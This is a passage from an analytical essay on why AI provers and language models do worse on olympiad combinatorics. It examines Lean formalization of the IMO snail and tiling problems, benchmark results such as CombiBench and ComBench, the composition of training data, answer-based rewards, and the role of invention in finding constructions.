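4. A path is a list of cells that starts in the first row, ends in the last row and always moves to an adjacent cell.
5. The result of an attempt is the first cell on the path that contains a monster, or "none".
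6. A strategy is a function that takes the results so far and returns the path for the next attempt.
7. A strategy forces a win in k attempts if, for every placement, at least one of its first k results is "none".

The theorem itself then takes one line:

`IsLeast {k | ∃ s : Strategy 2022, s.ForcesWinIn k} answer`

In words, the answer is the smallest k for which some strategy forces a win in k attempts.

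Some of these definitions required the writer to choose how to model the problem. On the exam paper the snail moves one cell at a time, but in Lean it chooses a complete path before each attempt. The two versions are equivalent because every cell the snail enters before meeting a monster is empty, so it can decide in advance how it would continue. Another writer could have modelled single moves, which would have required different lemmas.

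It is also easy to get the statement wrong. The theorem must state that a single strategy works for every placement of the monsters. If the writer swaps the quantifiers, so that each placement only needs some strategy that beats it, the strategy can depend on where the monsters are. With 2022 monsters and 2023 columns, one column is always empty, so the answer would be 1 instead of 3.

Mathlib's general definition of a game covers only two-player games in which both players can see everything and a player who cannot move loses. The snail problem has one player and hidden information, and the task is to find how quickly that player can finish. Few IMO games fit Mathlib's definition, so Myers recommends writing a new one for each game.

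AlphaProof's format turned such definitions into assumptions of the theorem. Harmonic's statement of the 2025 tiling problem does the same. It introduces an arbitrary collection called `GoodCover`, then assumes that a set of tiles belongs to it exactly when the tiles don't overlap and leave one uncovered square in each row and column. The company's chief executive posted the statement in *Harmonic* (Meiburg, 2025), a discussion on the Lean users' forum.

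One assumption of this kind causes little trouble, but the snail problem would need a chain of them, because strategies depend on paths and paths depend on cells. Myers is certain that the format makes combinatorics problems harder to state, but less sure that it makes them harder to solve. He suspects that AlphaProof's training on variants of each problem partly compensated.

### How a short argument becomes a long proof

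The snail problem has a short solution in ordinary language. Two attempts are not enough, because the snail could meet a monster in the first cell it enters in the second row, and then, on the next attempt, in the first cell it enters in the third row.

Three attempts are enough. The snail first walks along the second row until it finds the monster there. If that monster is not at the edge of the board, the snail goes down on the monster's left, steps underneath it and follows that column to the last row. The only possible obstacle is a monster in the third row, just to the left of that column. If the snail meets one, it goes round the other side, which must be clear because the third row has only one monster. If the monster in the second row is at the edge, the snail needs a different route, shaped like a staircase.

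Myers's complete Lean proof, documented in the Lean community's *IMO 2024 Q5*, has more than 30 lemmas about monsters, paths and strategies before the argument that two attempts are not enough. Many state facts that a contestant would never write down, such as that every path visits every row.

The argument about two attempts relies on a lemma that a path first enters a row from the cell directly above. If the cell above the snail's entry to the third row contains the second row's monster, the attempt has already failed. Otherwise, that monster is in a different column, so the rules allow another monster where the snail enters the third row.

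Symmetry arguments also take work to formalize. A contestant can prove the case for the left edge of the board and say that the right edge is the same. In Lean, Myers defines the mirror image of a cell, a placement and a path, then proves that the first monster on a mirrored path is the mirror image of the first monster on the original path.

For the staircase, a contestant can draw a picture, but Lean needs a formula. If rows and columns are numbered from 0 and the monster is at the left edge, cell number i of the path is

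(⌊(i + 1)/2⌋, ⌊i/2⌋ + 1),

except for the last cell. This gives (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 2), (2, 2) and so on. If the snail meets a monster on the staircase, its third path leaves the staircase just before that monster's row, goes down into the row, turns left and follows the first column to the end. The formula for this path has three parts, and Lean also needs a proof that the path never jumps where one part ends and the next begins.

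In *Why did AlphaProof fail at IMO combinatorial problems?*, a commenter replying to ckcheng used this problem to argue that we should expect formal proofs to be significantly longer in combinatorics than in other subjects. A few sentences about the monsters can earn full marks at the IMO because readers fill in the details.

The Mathlib archive of IMO solutions supports this prediction. In the discussion that Meiburg started, Myers reports that the two longest solutions in the archive are his own proofs of problem 5 (the snail problem) and problem 3 from 2024, the two that AlphaProof missed. Myers had set out to formalize all six problems from that year, so he didn't pick these two for their length. His proof of problem 6, a functional equation, is shorter than his proof of the snail problem, although Chen rates problem 6 as slightly harder. These proof lengths are the best evidence for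 the formalization explanation, but they come from one person's proofs of one year's problems.

### What provers can do with a correct statement

The CombiBench benchmark (2025) has 100 combinatorics problems that people have already stated in Lean, so it tests only the proofs. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (2025) reports an early result for a prover trained mainly on algebra and number theory. Its set-up suited 77 of the problems. The prover was given the correct answers and 16 attempts at each problem, but proved only 12 of the 77.

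Scores have risen a lot since then. The table combines that paper's results with those from *VERITAS* (2026), a search method that uses feedback from Lean, and from two pages on Wizwand, a site that collects benchmark scores (*Formal Theorem Proving on Combibench* and *Theorem Proving on CombiBench Combinatorics*).

| System | Reported | Problems in the test | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina-Prover Preview | April 2025 | 100 | 7% |
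| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | April 2025 | 100 | 12% |
| Seed-Prover 1.0 | December 2025 | 100 | 39% |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | December 2025 | 100 | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 43 | 28% |
| Hilbert | April 2026 | 43 | 42% |
| DreamProver | April 2026 | 43 | 63% |
| VERITAS | June 2026 | 55 | 31% |

Only the first four rows are roughly comparable, since the others use different selections of problems. Computing budgets also varied, and Wizwand's figures are second-hand. But the best score on the full benchmark quadrupled in eight months, while the problems and the formal language stayed essentially the same. The language therefore can't have made most of the problems that early provers missed unsolvable for provers.

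Success on CombiBench doesn't necessarily mean success at the olympiad level. Of the 55 problems in the *VERITAS* test, 29 are textbook exercises and 26 are competition problems. The method solved 17 problems, most of them textbook exercises, so it solved at most 8 of the competition problems.

CombiBench has no matching set of algebra problems, so it can't show how much of the difficulty is specific to combinatorics. *FormalMATH* (Yu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared subjects on a much larger set of 5,560 Lean statements. Goedel-Prover, a specialised Lean prover, solved 17.47% of the high-school algebra problems but none in discrete mathematics, the field that includes combinatorics. Twelve experts, whom the paper describes as IMO medallist level, had checked the translations, so faulty statements are an unlikely cause. But the prover had trained on very little discrete mathematics, which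 could explain the zero equally well.

### Can models translate the problems themselves?

Yu and colleagues also measured how often automatic translation works. Lean accepted 92.4% of the model-written statements as grammatically valid. Only 32.7% passed when several language models compared the statements with the original problems, and 21.7% remained after further checks. Most of the failures were grammatically valid statements with the wrong meaning.

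The models unanimously rated a translation as faithful for about 30% of the high-school competition problems, but for only 4.63% of those from one undergraduate collection. Translation success depends on the type of problem, but these rates don't separate combinatorics from other competition subjects, so they can't show that combinatorics is harder to translate than other subjects at the same level.

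People translated the 2024 contest problems by hand, so automatic translation can't directly explain AlphaProof's two failures that year. It could have hurt AlphaProof indirectly, though, because Gemini translated the roughly one million problems used in training. If Gemini made more mistakes in combinatorics, AlphaProof's training in that subject would have been less useful.

### Which failures does the explanation fit?

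The formalization explanation fits the snail problem well, but the other two unsolved problems of 2024 and 2025 do not have long Lean statements. The self-counting sequence of 2024 needs little more than a way to count earlier terms, which Mathlib has. The tiling problem of 2025 is also short to state, because Mathlib can describe a rectangular tile as an interval between two corner squares. Harmonic's statement of it is a single theorem with one defined collection, yet Aristotle didn't solve the problem. Awkward statements could therefore explain at most one of the three failures, although long proofs may have contributed to the others.

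Geometry is even stronger evidence against the argument about statements. In *IMO Lean formalization conventions*, Myers lists 32 geometry problems from 2006 to 2025, of which 18 needed definitions that Mathlib lacked. He found no comparable gaps for problems without geometrical elements. Myers (2025) explains in *IMO 2024 shortlist statments* that he left geometry out of his Lean statements for the 2024 shortlist for this reason.

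AI systems reached olympiad level in geometry first because developers used a small language built for the subject instead of Lean. Such a language would be harder to build for combinatorics. Most geometry problems use the same points, lines and circles, while a combinatorics problem may introduce its own board, rules and players.

### Formal proofs of combinatorics problems since 2025

Formal systems have since produced long combinatorial proofs. Harmonic published Aristotle's Lean proofs of the first five problems of 2025, including problems 1 and 5, which are partly combinatorial. According to a participant in Meiburg's discussion, these two proofs are 96,000 and 98,000 characters long, about twice the length of the longest human proof in the collection he checked. A separate system supplied the final answers, but Aristotle found the proofs.

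The proof of problem 1 also meets a stricter standard than some of Aristotle's other proofs. Forum users noticed that the proofs of problems 3 and 4, which are number theory, rely on a tactic that makes Lean accept a compiled program's output without checking it. Myers would not count such proofs as formally verified. The users did not find this tactic in the proofs of problems 1 and 5.

ByteDance's results suggest that long formal proofs are not specific to combinatorics. The *Seed Prover Announcement* reports that Seed-Prover found only the correct construction for problem 1, in combinatorics, during the competition, then completed a 4,000-line proof after four days of search. Problem 4, in number theory, also took 4,000 lines and three days of search. These two problems were the easiest for the human team discussed earlier, so they make a fairly good comparison. But machine proofs tend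 to be much less tidy than human ones, so their length is only a rough measure of how much detail Lean requires.

The evidence for 2026 is thinner. Cline gave its graders Lean solutions to that year's problems as a reference, so formal solutions existed by the time of the test, but this doesn't show that an AI system found them or that they covered both combinatorial games.

### How much of the gap could Lean explain?

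Models that worked entirely in prose also did worse in combinatorics, which a formal language can't have caused. GPT-5 scored about 25 percentage points lower in combinatorics than in number theory on IMO-AnswerBench, and Google's and OpenAI's prose systems both failed to solve the 2025 tiling problem.

AlphaProof had a larger gap between number theory and combinatorics than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did, and comparing them gives a very rough idea of how much Lean might have added to it. Measuring the gap in log-odds makes the comparison possible even though the systems have different overall success rates. On past IMO problems, AlphaProof's gap was 1.6 with its smallest computing budget and 2.5 with its largest. On IMO-AnswerBench, the gap was 1.0 for GPT-5 and 1.3 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

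If the prose models' gap is the one that would exist without Lean, it accounts for about 40% to 80% of AlphaProof's gap. The remaining 20% to 60% includes the effects of both Lean and other differences, such as the mix of difficulty, AlphaProof's training and the requirement to prove its answers. Difficulties with Lean therefore probably account for less than half of AlphaProof's gap.

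## Whether training data explains the gap

AI systems may do worse in combinatorics because they have had less useful practice in it. Training collections may contain too few combinatorics problems, or what a system learns from one problem may not help with the next. Systems may also learn combinatorics poorly because developers often reward a model for the right final answer, however poor its argument.

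### How much of each subject is in the training data

*Closing the Data Loop* (2026) gives the mix of subjects in ODA-Math-460k, an open training set. Algebra makes up 44.8% of the problems and geometry 20–22%. Number theory, calculus, and discrete mathematics with probability have about 11% each. Algebra's share is larger, at 53.6%, in another open set, AM-Thinking-distilled.

By these figures, combinatorics makes up a far smaller share of the training data than algebra, but about the same share as number theory. Yet most models of 2025 scored about 25 points higher in number theory than in combinatorics on IMO-AnswerBench. The comparison is loose, since those models trained on other data, and the discrete category includes probability exercises that may be of little use for olympiad problems. Still, models do well in number theory despite its small share, so a small share alone is unlikely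 to explain their low scores in combinatorics.

These shares also don't reflect how hard the problems are. According to *Patch the Distribution Mismatch* (2026), the NuminaMath-CoT collection mixes Chinese school exercises with contest and olympiad problems. Thousands of school equations would raise algebra's share without teaching a model much about olympiad algebra.

Combinatorics problems may be scarcer in Lean than in prose. In the benchmark by Sun and colleagues, combinatorics makes up 54 of the 200 problems stated in prose (27%) but only 14 of the 150 stated in Lean (9%). Algebra makes up 79 of those 150. The benchmark is a test rather than a training set, but collections for training provers could easily be just as lopsided.

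Many formal training problems also lack a proof to learn from. *Ax-Prover* (2025) describes NuminaMath-LEAN, a set of about 104,000 competition problems in Lean. The prover Kimina-Prover solved 25% of them during its training, people proved another 11%, and 64% have no proof. Most of the available proofs are therefore for problems an existing prover could already solve.

AlphaProof had far more formal problems, because Gemini translated about a million problems into some 80 million Lean statements. But the translations were much worse in combinatorics. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* reports that, in a test on 50 past IMO problems, experts accepted 81.3% of the translations in algebra, 76.9% in number theory and 33.3% in combinatorics. These rates are consistent with 13 of 16, 10 of 13 and 7 of 21 problems. The difference between combinatorics and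 the other two subjects combined is about 3.6 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

Translation errors can make a subject's small share of the training data much smaller. If AlphaProof's million problems had the same mix as ODA-Math-460k, and Gemini translated them as accurately as it did the IMO problems, the ratio of algebra to discrete mathematics would be about 4 to 1 among the original problems but about 10 to 1 among the correct translations. The real effect was probably smaller, because many of the million problems must have been easier to translate than IMO problems, and a mistranslated statement still gives AlphaProof something to prove or disprove.

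AlphaProof also practises less on problems it can't solve. After eight failed attempts at a problem, the training system cuts that problem's priority to a tenth, and the network doesn't train on failed attempts. A subject in which AlphaProof starts out weak will therefore supply few training examples, whatever its share of the original problems, so the shortage of data is partly a result of the weakness.

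Mathlib is another source of training data. AlphaProof first learned from steps in Mathlib's proofs, which also made up a tenth of its later training examples. Chang asked other Lean users whether Mathlib has fewer theorems in combinatorics than in other fields, but nobody in the discussion offered a count. Chang also questioned whether a shortage would matter, since olympiad combinatorics may not use many deep theorems.

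### Does practice on one problem help with the next?

Kevin Buzzard's contrast between greatest common divisors and the snail problem also applies to training data. A theorem about remainders can help with hundreds of number theory problems, while a combinatorics problem may use nothing from Mathlib.

Google DeepMind's additions to Lean show how widely some tools can be reused. The team wrote about 100 elementary theorems and some tactics for simplifying numbers and lists. It also sped up Mathlib tactics that AlphaProof used often, such as linarith, which proves inequalities by adding up simpler ones. Combinatorics proofs can also use linarith, but usually only after someone has found the right objects to count.

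The prover LEAP provides some direct evidence, since reusing proved lemmas helped it with hard problems in algebra and number theory but not in combinatorics.

However, some hard combinatorics problems do have a standard theorem that helps. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *ComBench*, a benchmark of 100 olympiad combinatorics problems, point to a short proof for the 2025 tiling problem that relies on the Erdős–Szekeres theorem. The uncovered squares, one in each row and column, give an ordering of the numbers from 1 to 2025. Let a be the length of the longest increasing sequence that remains after deleting some of the numbers, and b the length of the longest decreasing one. The theorem says that

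ab ≥ 2025, and so a + b ≥ 2√(ab) ≥ 90.

The smallest number of tiles in Problem 6 of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad is 2112, or 2025 + 90 − 3. A model may well know the relevant theorem, Erdős–Szekeres, from its training. The difficulty is seeing that a question about tiles is also a question about increasing and decreasing sequences, and then proving how the lengths of those sequences limit the number of tiles.

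Practice in combinatorics may also be spread over more kinds of problem. The combinatorics set compiled by Luong and colleagues covers ten kinds, including graphs, tilings, games and repeated operations, and a trick for tilings may be useless in a game. But their number theory set also varies, with equations in whole numbers, divisibility, polynomials and sequences, so we can't tell from a list of topics whether practice carries over better in one subject than in the other.

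### Rewarding the right answer

In reinforcement learning with short answers, a model writes several solutions to a problem, and a program scores each one 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. A flawed argument that reaches the correct answer therefore gets the same score as a perfect proof.

This reward suits problems with one short answer that is hard to guess. Many algebra and number theory problems have such an answer, although in number theory a model can often find it by trying small cases. The reward suits geometry less well. The geometry problems at the last three IMOs all asked for a proof, so to use this reward, a developer would have to turn such problems into calculations of lengths or angles.

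Some combinatorics problems, such as those that ask for a count or for the smallest or largest possible number, have answers that a program can check. A question about whether some arrangement exists may have a yes-or-no answer, which a guess gets right half the time. The 2024 problem about a self-counting sequence asks only for a proof, so training that relies on checkable answers can't use it. The answer to the snail problem is 3, which a model could easily guess without knowing why two attempts aren't enough.

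Many combinatorics questions have checkable answers. In *RealMath* (2025), 28.9% of the fixed-answer questions taken from mathematics research papers were in combinatorics, compared with 10.2% in number theory. The mix at olympiads may differ, but developers could probably find plenty of combinatorics questions for this kind of training. It is unclear how much a model learns about proofs from them.

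In *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling*, Li, Zhan and colleagues (2026) built SU-01 by first training an existing reasoning model on 338,000 worked examples. They then trained it with an answer reward on 8,967 problems with checkable answers. The final stage used a proof reward, with another language model reading each complete solution and rewarding it only if the whole argument was sound. The table shows scores on IMO-AnswerBench and on the two parts of IMO-ProofBench, its companion set of proof problems.

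| Training stage | IMO-AnswerBench | ProofBench, basic | ProofBench, advanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 69.2% | 33.8% | 6.2% |
| After worked examples | 59.8% | 57.6% | 14.8% |
| After answer reward | 77.2% | 76.7% | 25.2% |
| After proof reward | 77.5% | 77.1% | 38.1% |

The proof scores rose by 19.1 and 10.4 points during the answer-reward stage, so the model learned more than how to guess. In the last stage, which added the proof reward, the advanced proof score rose another 12.9 points while the answer score barely changed. A model can therefore get much better at hard proofs without getting more answers right. The proof reward may not account for the whole gain, because the last stage also added 16,287 proof-style problems and practice in repairing failed solutions.

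These scores combine all subjects, so they don't show whether combinatorics gained more or less than the rest. The proof reward did not remove every weakness in combinatorics. With repeated rounds of checking and repair, SU-01 earned full marks on the first five problems of the 2025 IMO but none on the tiling problem. Li and colleagues blame an invalid step that rearranged the columns of the grid. Moving a column can split a tile that covers several columns, so the number of tiles may change.

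AlphaProof is stronger evidence that answer rewards don't explain the whole gap. It learns only from proofs and disproofs that Lean accepts, so it gets no reward for a lucky guess. Yet its gap between number theory and combinatorics was wider than those of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Developers could also reward constructions directly. For half of ComBench's problems, the model must supply an explicit object, such as a colouring or a tiling, and a short program checks that it meets the conditions. Zhang and colleagues use these programs to evaluate models. If developers used them in training, it would be much harder for a model to earn a reward by luck than when the answer is a single number.

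### Experiments that change what a model has practised

In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested how far training carries over to new problems. They argue that large collections such as NuminaMath and Omni-MATH mix so many topics and difficulty levels that it is hard to tell which skill explains a model's success. So they wrote 40 programs that each generate one type of problem, at about the level of the AIME, an American contest with numerical answers. They then used reinforcement learning to train small Qwen models on 1,000 problems at a time.

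The researchers tested the models on harder problems of the same type, on problems that combine two practised skills, and on problems that look familiar but need a different method. As an example of the third kind, a model might practise counting five-letter words from a limited supply of letters by going through the cases. The new problem asks for the number of words of length n when there are n − 1 copies each of three letters. Going through cases is impractical for a general n, but there are 3ⁿ words without the limit, and only the three that repeat a single letter break it, so the answer is 3ⁿ − 3.

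The table gives results for one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Problem family | Test problems | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | Practised level | +61 |
| Logic puzzles | Harder | +53 |
| Geometry | Practised level | +31 |
| Geometry | Harder | +8 |
| Greatest common divisors | One level harder | +4 |
| Rotated polygons | Practised skill | Nearly +70 |
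| Patterns in random letters | Practised skill | +16 |
| Common divisors with polynomial roots | Two practised skills combined | 0 |
| Rank of a matrix | Practised method | +56 |
| Rank of a matrix | Different method needed | −30 |

Training mostly helped with problems similar to those in the training data. When a problem needed a different method, accuracy usually stayed near zero, though on matrix rank problems it fell from 70% to about 40%. More training on known methods may therefore do little to help a model solve problems that need a new one.

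But these results don't show that training generally helps less with combinatorics than with other subjects. The problems about patterns in letters are the only ones in the table that OMEGA classes as combinatorics. Scores on the logic puzzles, which also require searching through many combinations, rose a great deal even at harder levels. The models were also far smaller than those that reached gold at the IMO.

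*Select and Improve* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of exposure. Two versions of a model first learned from worked examples of single exercises in a finite field, a number system with finitely many elements. One version also saw examples that chained two exercises together. Both then went through reinforcement learning on chains of three to five exercises. The version that had seen two-exercise chains improved substantially, while the other didn't improve at all, even though it could do the single exercises. A gap in the early examples can therefore prevent later learning. This makes the data explanation more plausible, but finite-field exercises differ greatly from olympiad combinatorics.

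*EEFSUVA* (Khatibi, Radamovich and Brenner, 2025) collected problems that models were less likely to have been trained on. Its 39 problems come mostly from olympiads in Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union, with a few from works by the mathematician Vladimir Arnold. All have numerical answers, and none are geometry. GPT-5 Thinking solved 36% and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved none, even with a second attempt at each problem they missed.

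GPT-5 solved 25% of the combinatorics problems, 25% of the graph theory problems and 43% of the number theory problems. These percentages are consistent with 5 correct answers out of 20 in combinatorics and graph theory together, and 3 out of 7 in number theory. One fewer correct answer in number theory would have lowered its rate to 29%, close to the 25% in the other two subjects, so these results are very weak evidence of a difference between subjects.

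The test also does not show that unfamiliarity caused the low scores. Khatibi and colleagues chose problems that demand an extra, non-obvious step, and did not compare them with well-known problems of the same difficulty. Gemini's score of zero also suggests that the selection may have favoured problems it could not solve. Every problem was available online, most of them for at least five years, and Khatibi and colleagues say that the models had almost certainly seen such problems in training.

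IMO-AnswerBench offers a somewhat better test of familiarity because it uses rewritten versions of known problems. The rewriting lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score more in combinatorics than in number theory. If memory explains that difference, remembered solutions had been helping the model more in combinatorics, which doesn't fit well with the idea that it had seen too few combinatorics solutions.

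### The closest evidence to a direct test

A direct test would be to train two copies of the same model identically, except that one gets more combinatorics data, and compare their scores by subject. None of these experiments does that, so the data explanation is plausible but untested.

The IMO version of Deep Think outperformed the public version by a much larger margin in combinatorics than in number theory, which gives some support to the training data explanation. But the two versions may differ in much more than their training data.

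AlphaProof's test-time training is evidence against the training-data explanation. It gave the system plenty of practice on variants of each hard problem, whatever the subject, yet combinatorics gained least. Moving from a long tree search to the longest test-time training raised the log-odds of success by 0.49 in combinatorics, 0.68 in number theory and 0.85 in algebra, calculated from the solve rates in the supplement to *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*.

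Plenty of tailor-made problem variants therefore did not close the gap. This counts against the simplest data explanation, that combinatorics only lacks practice problems. Other data explanations remain possible, because AlphaProof started practising on the variants with whatever weaknesses its earlier training had left, and the variants may have been less useful in combinatorics than in algebra.

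## Whether combinatorics asks for invention that models lack

Extra practice helps only if it teaches the missing skill, which on one view is invention. Many olympiad combinatorics problems ask for the smallest or largest possible value of something. The solver has to guess a value that isn't obvious, build an object that attains it, and prove that no other object does better. If the guess is wrong, the solver ends up looking for a proof that doesn't exist.

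The 2025 tiling problem, the only problem that year's leading systems missed, shows how much invention this can take.

### The tiling problem in full

Matilda must leave exactly one square uncovered in each row and column of a 2025 × 2025 grid, using as few rectangular tiles as possible. The obvious plan is to leave a diagonal uncovered. Each row then needs one strip on each side of the diagonal, except the first and last rows, which need only one. That makes 2 × 2025 − 2 = 4048 tiles.

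This plan looks optimal on very small grids. *IMO 2025 Solution Notes* (Chen, 2025) gives the true minimum for an n × n grid as n + 2√n − 3, rounded up.

| Side of the grid | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 9 | 16 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiles with a diagonal uncovered | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 16 | 30 | 4048 |
| True minimum | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 12 | 21 | 2112 |

A solver who checks only the first two grids will conclude that the answer is 2n − 2. That formula first fails at n = 4, where one fewer tile is enough.

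The better pattern is easier to see on a 9 × 9 grid. Each letter below is one tile, and the dots are the uncovered squares.

```
A A . B B B C C C
A A D D D . C C C
A A D D D E E E .
F . D D D E E E G
F H H H . E E E G
F H H H I I I . G
. H H H I I I J J
K K K . I I I J J
K K K L L L . J J
```

Four 3 × 3 tiles (D, E, H and I) sit in a slightly twisted arrangement, and eight smaller tiles fill the edges, for a total of 12.

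The same pattern works on the full grid. Matilda leaves uncovered the square in row 45q + r and column 45r − q, for every q from 0 to 44 and every r from 1 to 45. Between these squares there is room for 44² = 1936 tiles of size 45 × 45, and 4 × 44 = 176 smaller tiles fill the edges. The total is 2112, or 2025 + 2·45 − 3. (Chen points out that the floor of the airport nearest the exam site has this pattern.)

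Proving that 2111 tiles are never enough is harder. The following proof uses the Erdős–Szekeres theorem, which Zhang and colleagues recommend for this problem.

1. Read the uncovered squares from left to right. The theorem gives a + b ≥ 90, where a and b are the lengths of the longest rising and falling chains of squares. To see why, label each uncovered square with the length of the longest falling chain that ends there. Squares with the same label form a rising chain, so each of the b labels occurs at most a times, and ab ≥ 2025.
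2. Draw a rising line from corner to corner through the squares of a longest rising chain, and a falling line between the other two corners through a longest falling chain. The lines cross once and divide the grid into top, right, bottom and left regions.
3. For each uncovered square in the top region, mark the square directly above it. In the right region, mark the square directly to the right, and do the same in the other two directions. An uncovered square on one line belongs to two regions and produces two marks. If the lines cross at an uncovered square, it produces four.
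4. No tile can cover two marks. If both marks come from the top region, the tile would also cover the higher of the two uncovered squares. If one comes from the top and one from the right, the tile could avoid the uncovered squares only if the top region's square were lower and further right than the other, which the rising line rules out. If they come from the top and bottom, the tile would stretch over both uncovered squares. The remaining cases are the same by symmetry.
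5. Matilda therefore needs at least as many tiles as there are marks on the grid. The uncovered squares produce at least 2025 + a + b marks. At most four fall outside the grid, one at each edge, because each outer row and column has only one uncovered square.

If a + b is at least 91, this gives at least 2025 + 91 − 4 = 2112 tiles.

If a + b = 90, then a and b must both be 45, and each of the 45 labels occurs exactly 45 times. A falling chain of 45 squares contains every label once, so it shares a square with each label's rising chain. If the two lines go through a shared square, that square produces four marks and the total rises by one. Matilda then needs at least 2025 + 90 + 1 − 4 = 2112 tiles.

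A school pupil could manage every step, but the solver has to invent the twisted pattern, the two chains and the marks, because none of them appear in the problem statement.

### Where models failed on the tiling problem

The language models of July 2025 apparently failed at the first step, finding the right answer. Burnham of Epoch AI infers this because no AI system got partial credit, and MathArena's marking scheme gives a point for a construction that attains 2112. An OpenAI researcher said that the company's model at least recognised that it didn't have the answer. The contest therefore gives little evidence about whether these models could have proved the bound if given the number.

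More attempts did not help a later system solve the tiling problem. *MaxProof* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a search method for MiniMax's M3 model. The model writes 32 proofs of a problem, criticises them, and then repairs or rewrites the most promising ones for up to ten rounds. A tournament between the surviving proofs picks the one to submit. The method raised M3's score on the 2025 IMO from 27 to 35, with full marks on problems 1 to 5 and none on the tiling problem.

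On problem 1, the best of the first 32 proofs earned 1 point, and repeated repair produced a full-mark proof in round 4. On problem 4, the best score rose from 5 to 7, but only in the last round. On the tiling problem, it stayed at 0 throughout. Chen and colleagues conclude that M3 lacked a workable approach and that the search was not at fault. This fits the invention view well, since the method can improve an idea in an early proof but can do little if no early proof contains one.

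MiniMax balanced M3's proof-training problems across the four subjects, so a shortage of combinatorics at that stage is an unlikely cause. It also removed the 2025 IMO problems and near-copies of them from that training, but M3's earlier, general training may still have included the solution.

Zhang and colleagues included the tiling problem in ComBench, their benchmark of olympiad combinatorics. Ten models from 2026 made four attempts each, and none produced a complete proof together with a valid tiling. The failures are informative because the solution had been public for months, and having seen it could only have made the problem easier.

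A later success would be much harder to interpret, because an ordinary 2026 model could reproduce a solution from its training data. To show that a model had invented the solution, a developer would need a model whose training data ended before the exam in July 2025, or at least convincing evidence that the data contained no solution.

### Long algebra in place of a picture

In Problem 1 of 2025, which needs much less invention, the contestant has to find how many of the n lines that cover the triangular array can be "sunny", meaning not parallel to any side of the triangle. Google's and OpenAI's systems still used paragraphs of algebra for a step that Chen makes in one sentence.

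Chen's solution reduces the problem to n = 3 by repeatedly removing a line that covers a whole side of the triangle. Such a line always exists when n is at least 4, because the edge of the triangle contains 3(n − 1) points. A line that doesn't run along a side goes through at most two of them, so n such lines would cover at most 2n, which is too few. The removed lines are never sunny, and a short check of the case n = 3 gives the answers 0, 1 and 3.

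Burnham suspects a lack of spatial intuition, because anyone who pictures the triangle can see that removing a side leaves a smaller one. M3 had trouble at a similar point, where its early proofs skipped the induction step and repairs had to add it. Its final proof also relied heavily on checking cases.

However, all three systems got full marks, so the weakness made their proofs longer but didn't stop them from solving the problem. It may also be fading, since Chen and colleagues say that the strongest closed models, such as GPT-5.5, can now write concise solutions to problems that are not especially hard. Poor spatial intuition could still matter more for the tiling problem, where the solver has to find the pattern before translating it into algebra.

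### Can models build the objects?

ComBench separates building an object from proving a theorem. Half of its problems require only a proof, while the other half also require an object that a program checks. A language model grades each proof 0, 1, 6 or 7. If the object fails the check, a 7 drops to a 6 and a 6 drops to a 1.

GPT-5.5 did best, averaging 65.4% over all attempts and 75.3% when only the best of four attempts counted. The table shows the four strongest models.

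| Model | Proof-only problems, average | Construction problems, average | Construction problems, best of four | Valid witnesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 62.4% | 68.4% | 77.7% | 75.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.1% | 64.5% | 78.3% | 75.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 43.5% | 63.4% | 83.7% | 75.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 37.8% | 52.6% | 67.7% | 62.5% |

Kimi K2.6 scores 19 points lower than GPT-5.5 on the proof-only problems, but it produces valid witnesses just as often and has the highest best-of-four score on the construction problems. Skill at building objects is therefore at least partly separate from skill at writing proofs.

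All four models scored higher on the construction problems than on the proof-only ones. These results don't support the simplest form of the invention view, that models can reason but can't construct. The construction problems may just be easier, since the two halves contain different problems, but the models could clearly solve some of them.

The witness test also omits some of the invention that the original problems require. One task uses a 2020 IMO problem about two cable-car companies on a mountain with n² stations. Contestants had to find the smallest number of cars per company that guarantees two stations linked by both. ComBench sets n to 33 and requires the model to build an example with exactly 1056 cars per company in which no two stations are linked by both. The answer to the original problem is one more than that, so the instructions reveal the number contestants had to find.

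When the instructions are less helpful, even a strong model can leave out the required construction. The task in Problem 6 of the 2022 IMO is to find the smallest number of "uphill paths" on an n × n board filled with the numbers 1 to n². GPT-5.5 found the right value, 2n² − 2n + 1, and proved that no board has fewer. To describe a board with exactly that many paths, it cited a "standard zig-zag deletion pattern" but never specified the pattern. The program rejected its witness, and the score fell from 6 to 1.

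Zhang and colleagues also report results by type of problem.

| Type | Problems | Average of ten models | Best model's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence and construction | 24 | 22.9% | 48.1% |
| Operations and strategies | 23 | 31.6% | 65.5% |
| Extremal (largest or smallest value) | 35 | 34.1% | 69.5% |
| Counting | 7 | 59.4% | 94.4% |
| Graph theory | 11 | 59.6% | 75.3% |

Existence and construction has the lowest score by a wide margin, but this is weaker evidence for the invention view than it seems. Of its 24 problems, 17 are in the proof-only half, so the low score mostly reflects incomplete proofs rather than failures to find a valid witness. There are no human scores to show whether these problems are also harder for people. Extremal problems, most of which do require a witness, have a middling score.

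Zhang and colleagues sorted 2,945 proof attempts that didn't receive full marks by their main fault. In 41.2% of them, the model had missed the central idea, such as an invariant or the principle behind a construction. Another 20.0% proved the wrong statement or had the wrong final value. For GPT-5.5 alone, a missing idea was the main fault in 85 of 174 failures. Gaps in otherwise sound arguments were much less common.

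Gemini 3.1 Pro marked all the proofs, including its own. Of 50 marks checked by hand, 45 were accepted, four were found debatable and one was rejected, so the broad pattern is probably reliable. However, ComBench covers only combinatorics, and models may miss the central idea just as often in algebra problems of the same difficulty.

Models also seem capable of invention, but not reliably. GPT-5.5 solved 68% of the construction problems at least once in four attempts, but only 42% in all four.

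### Guessing the answer as a separate step

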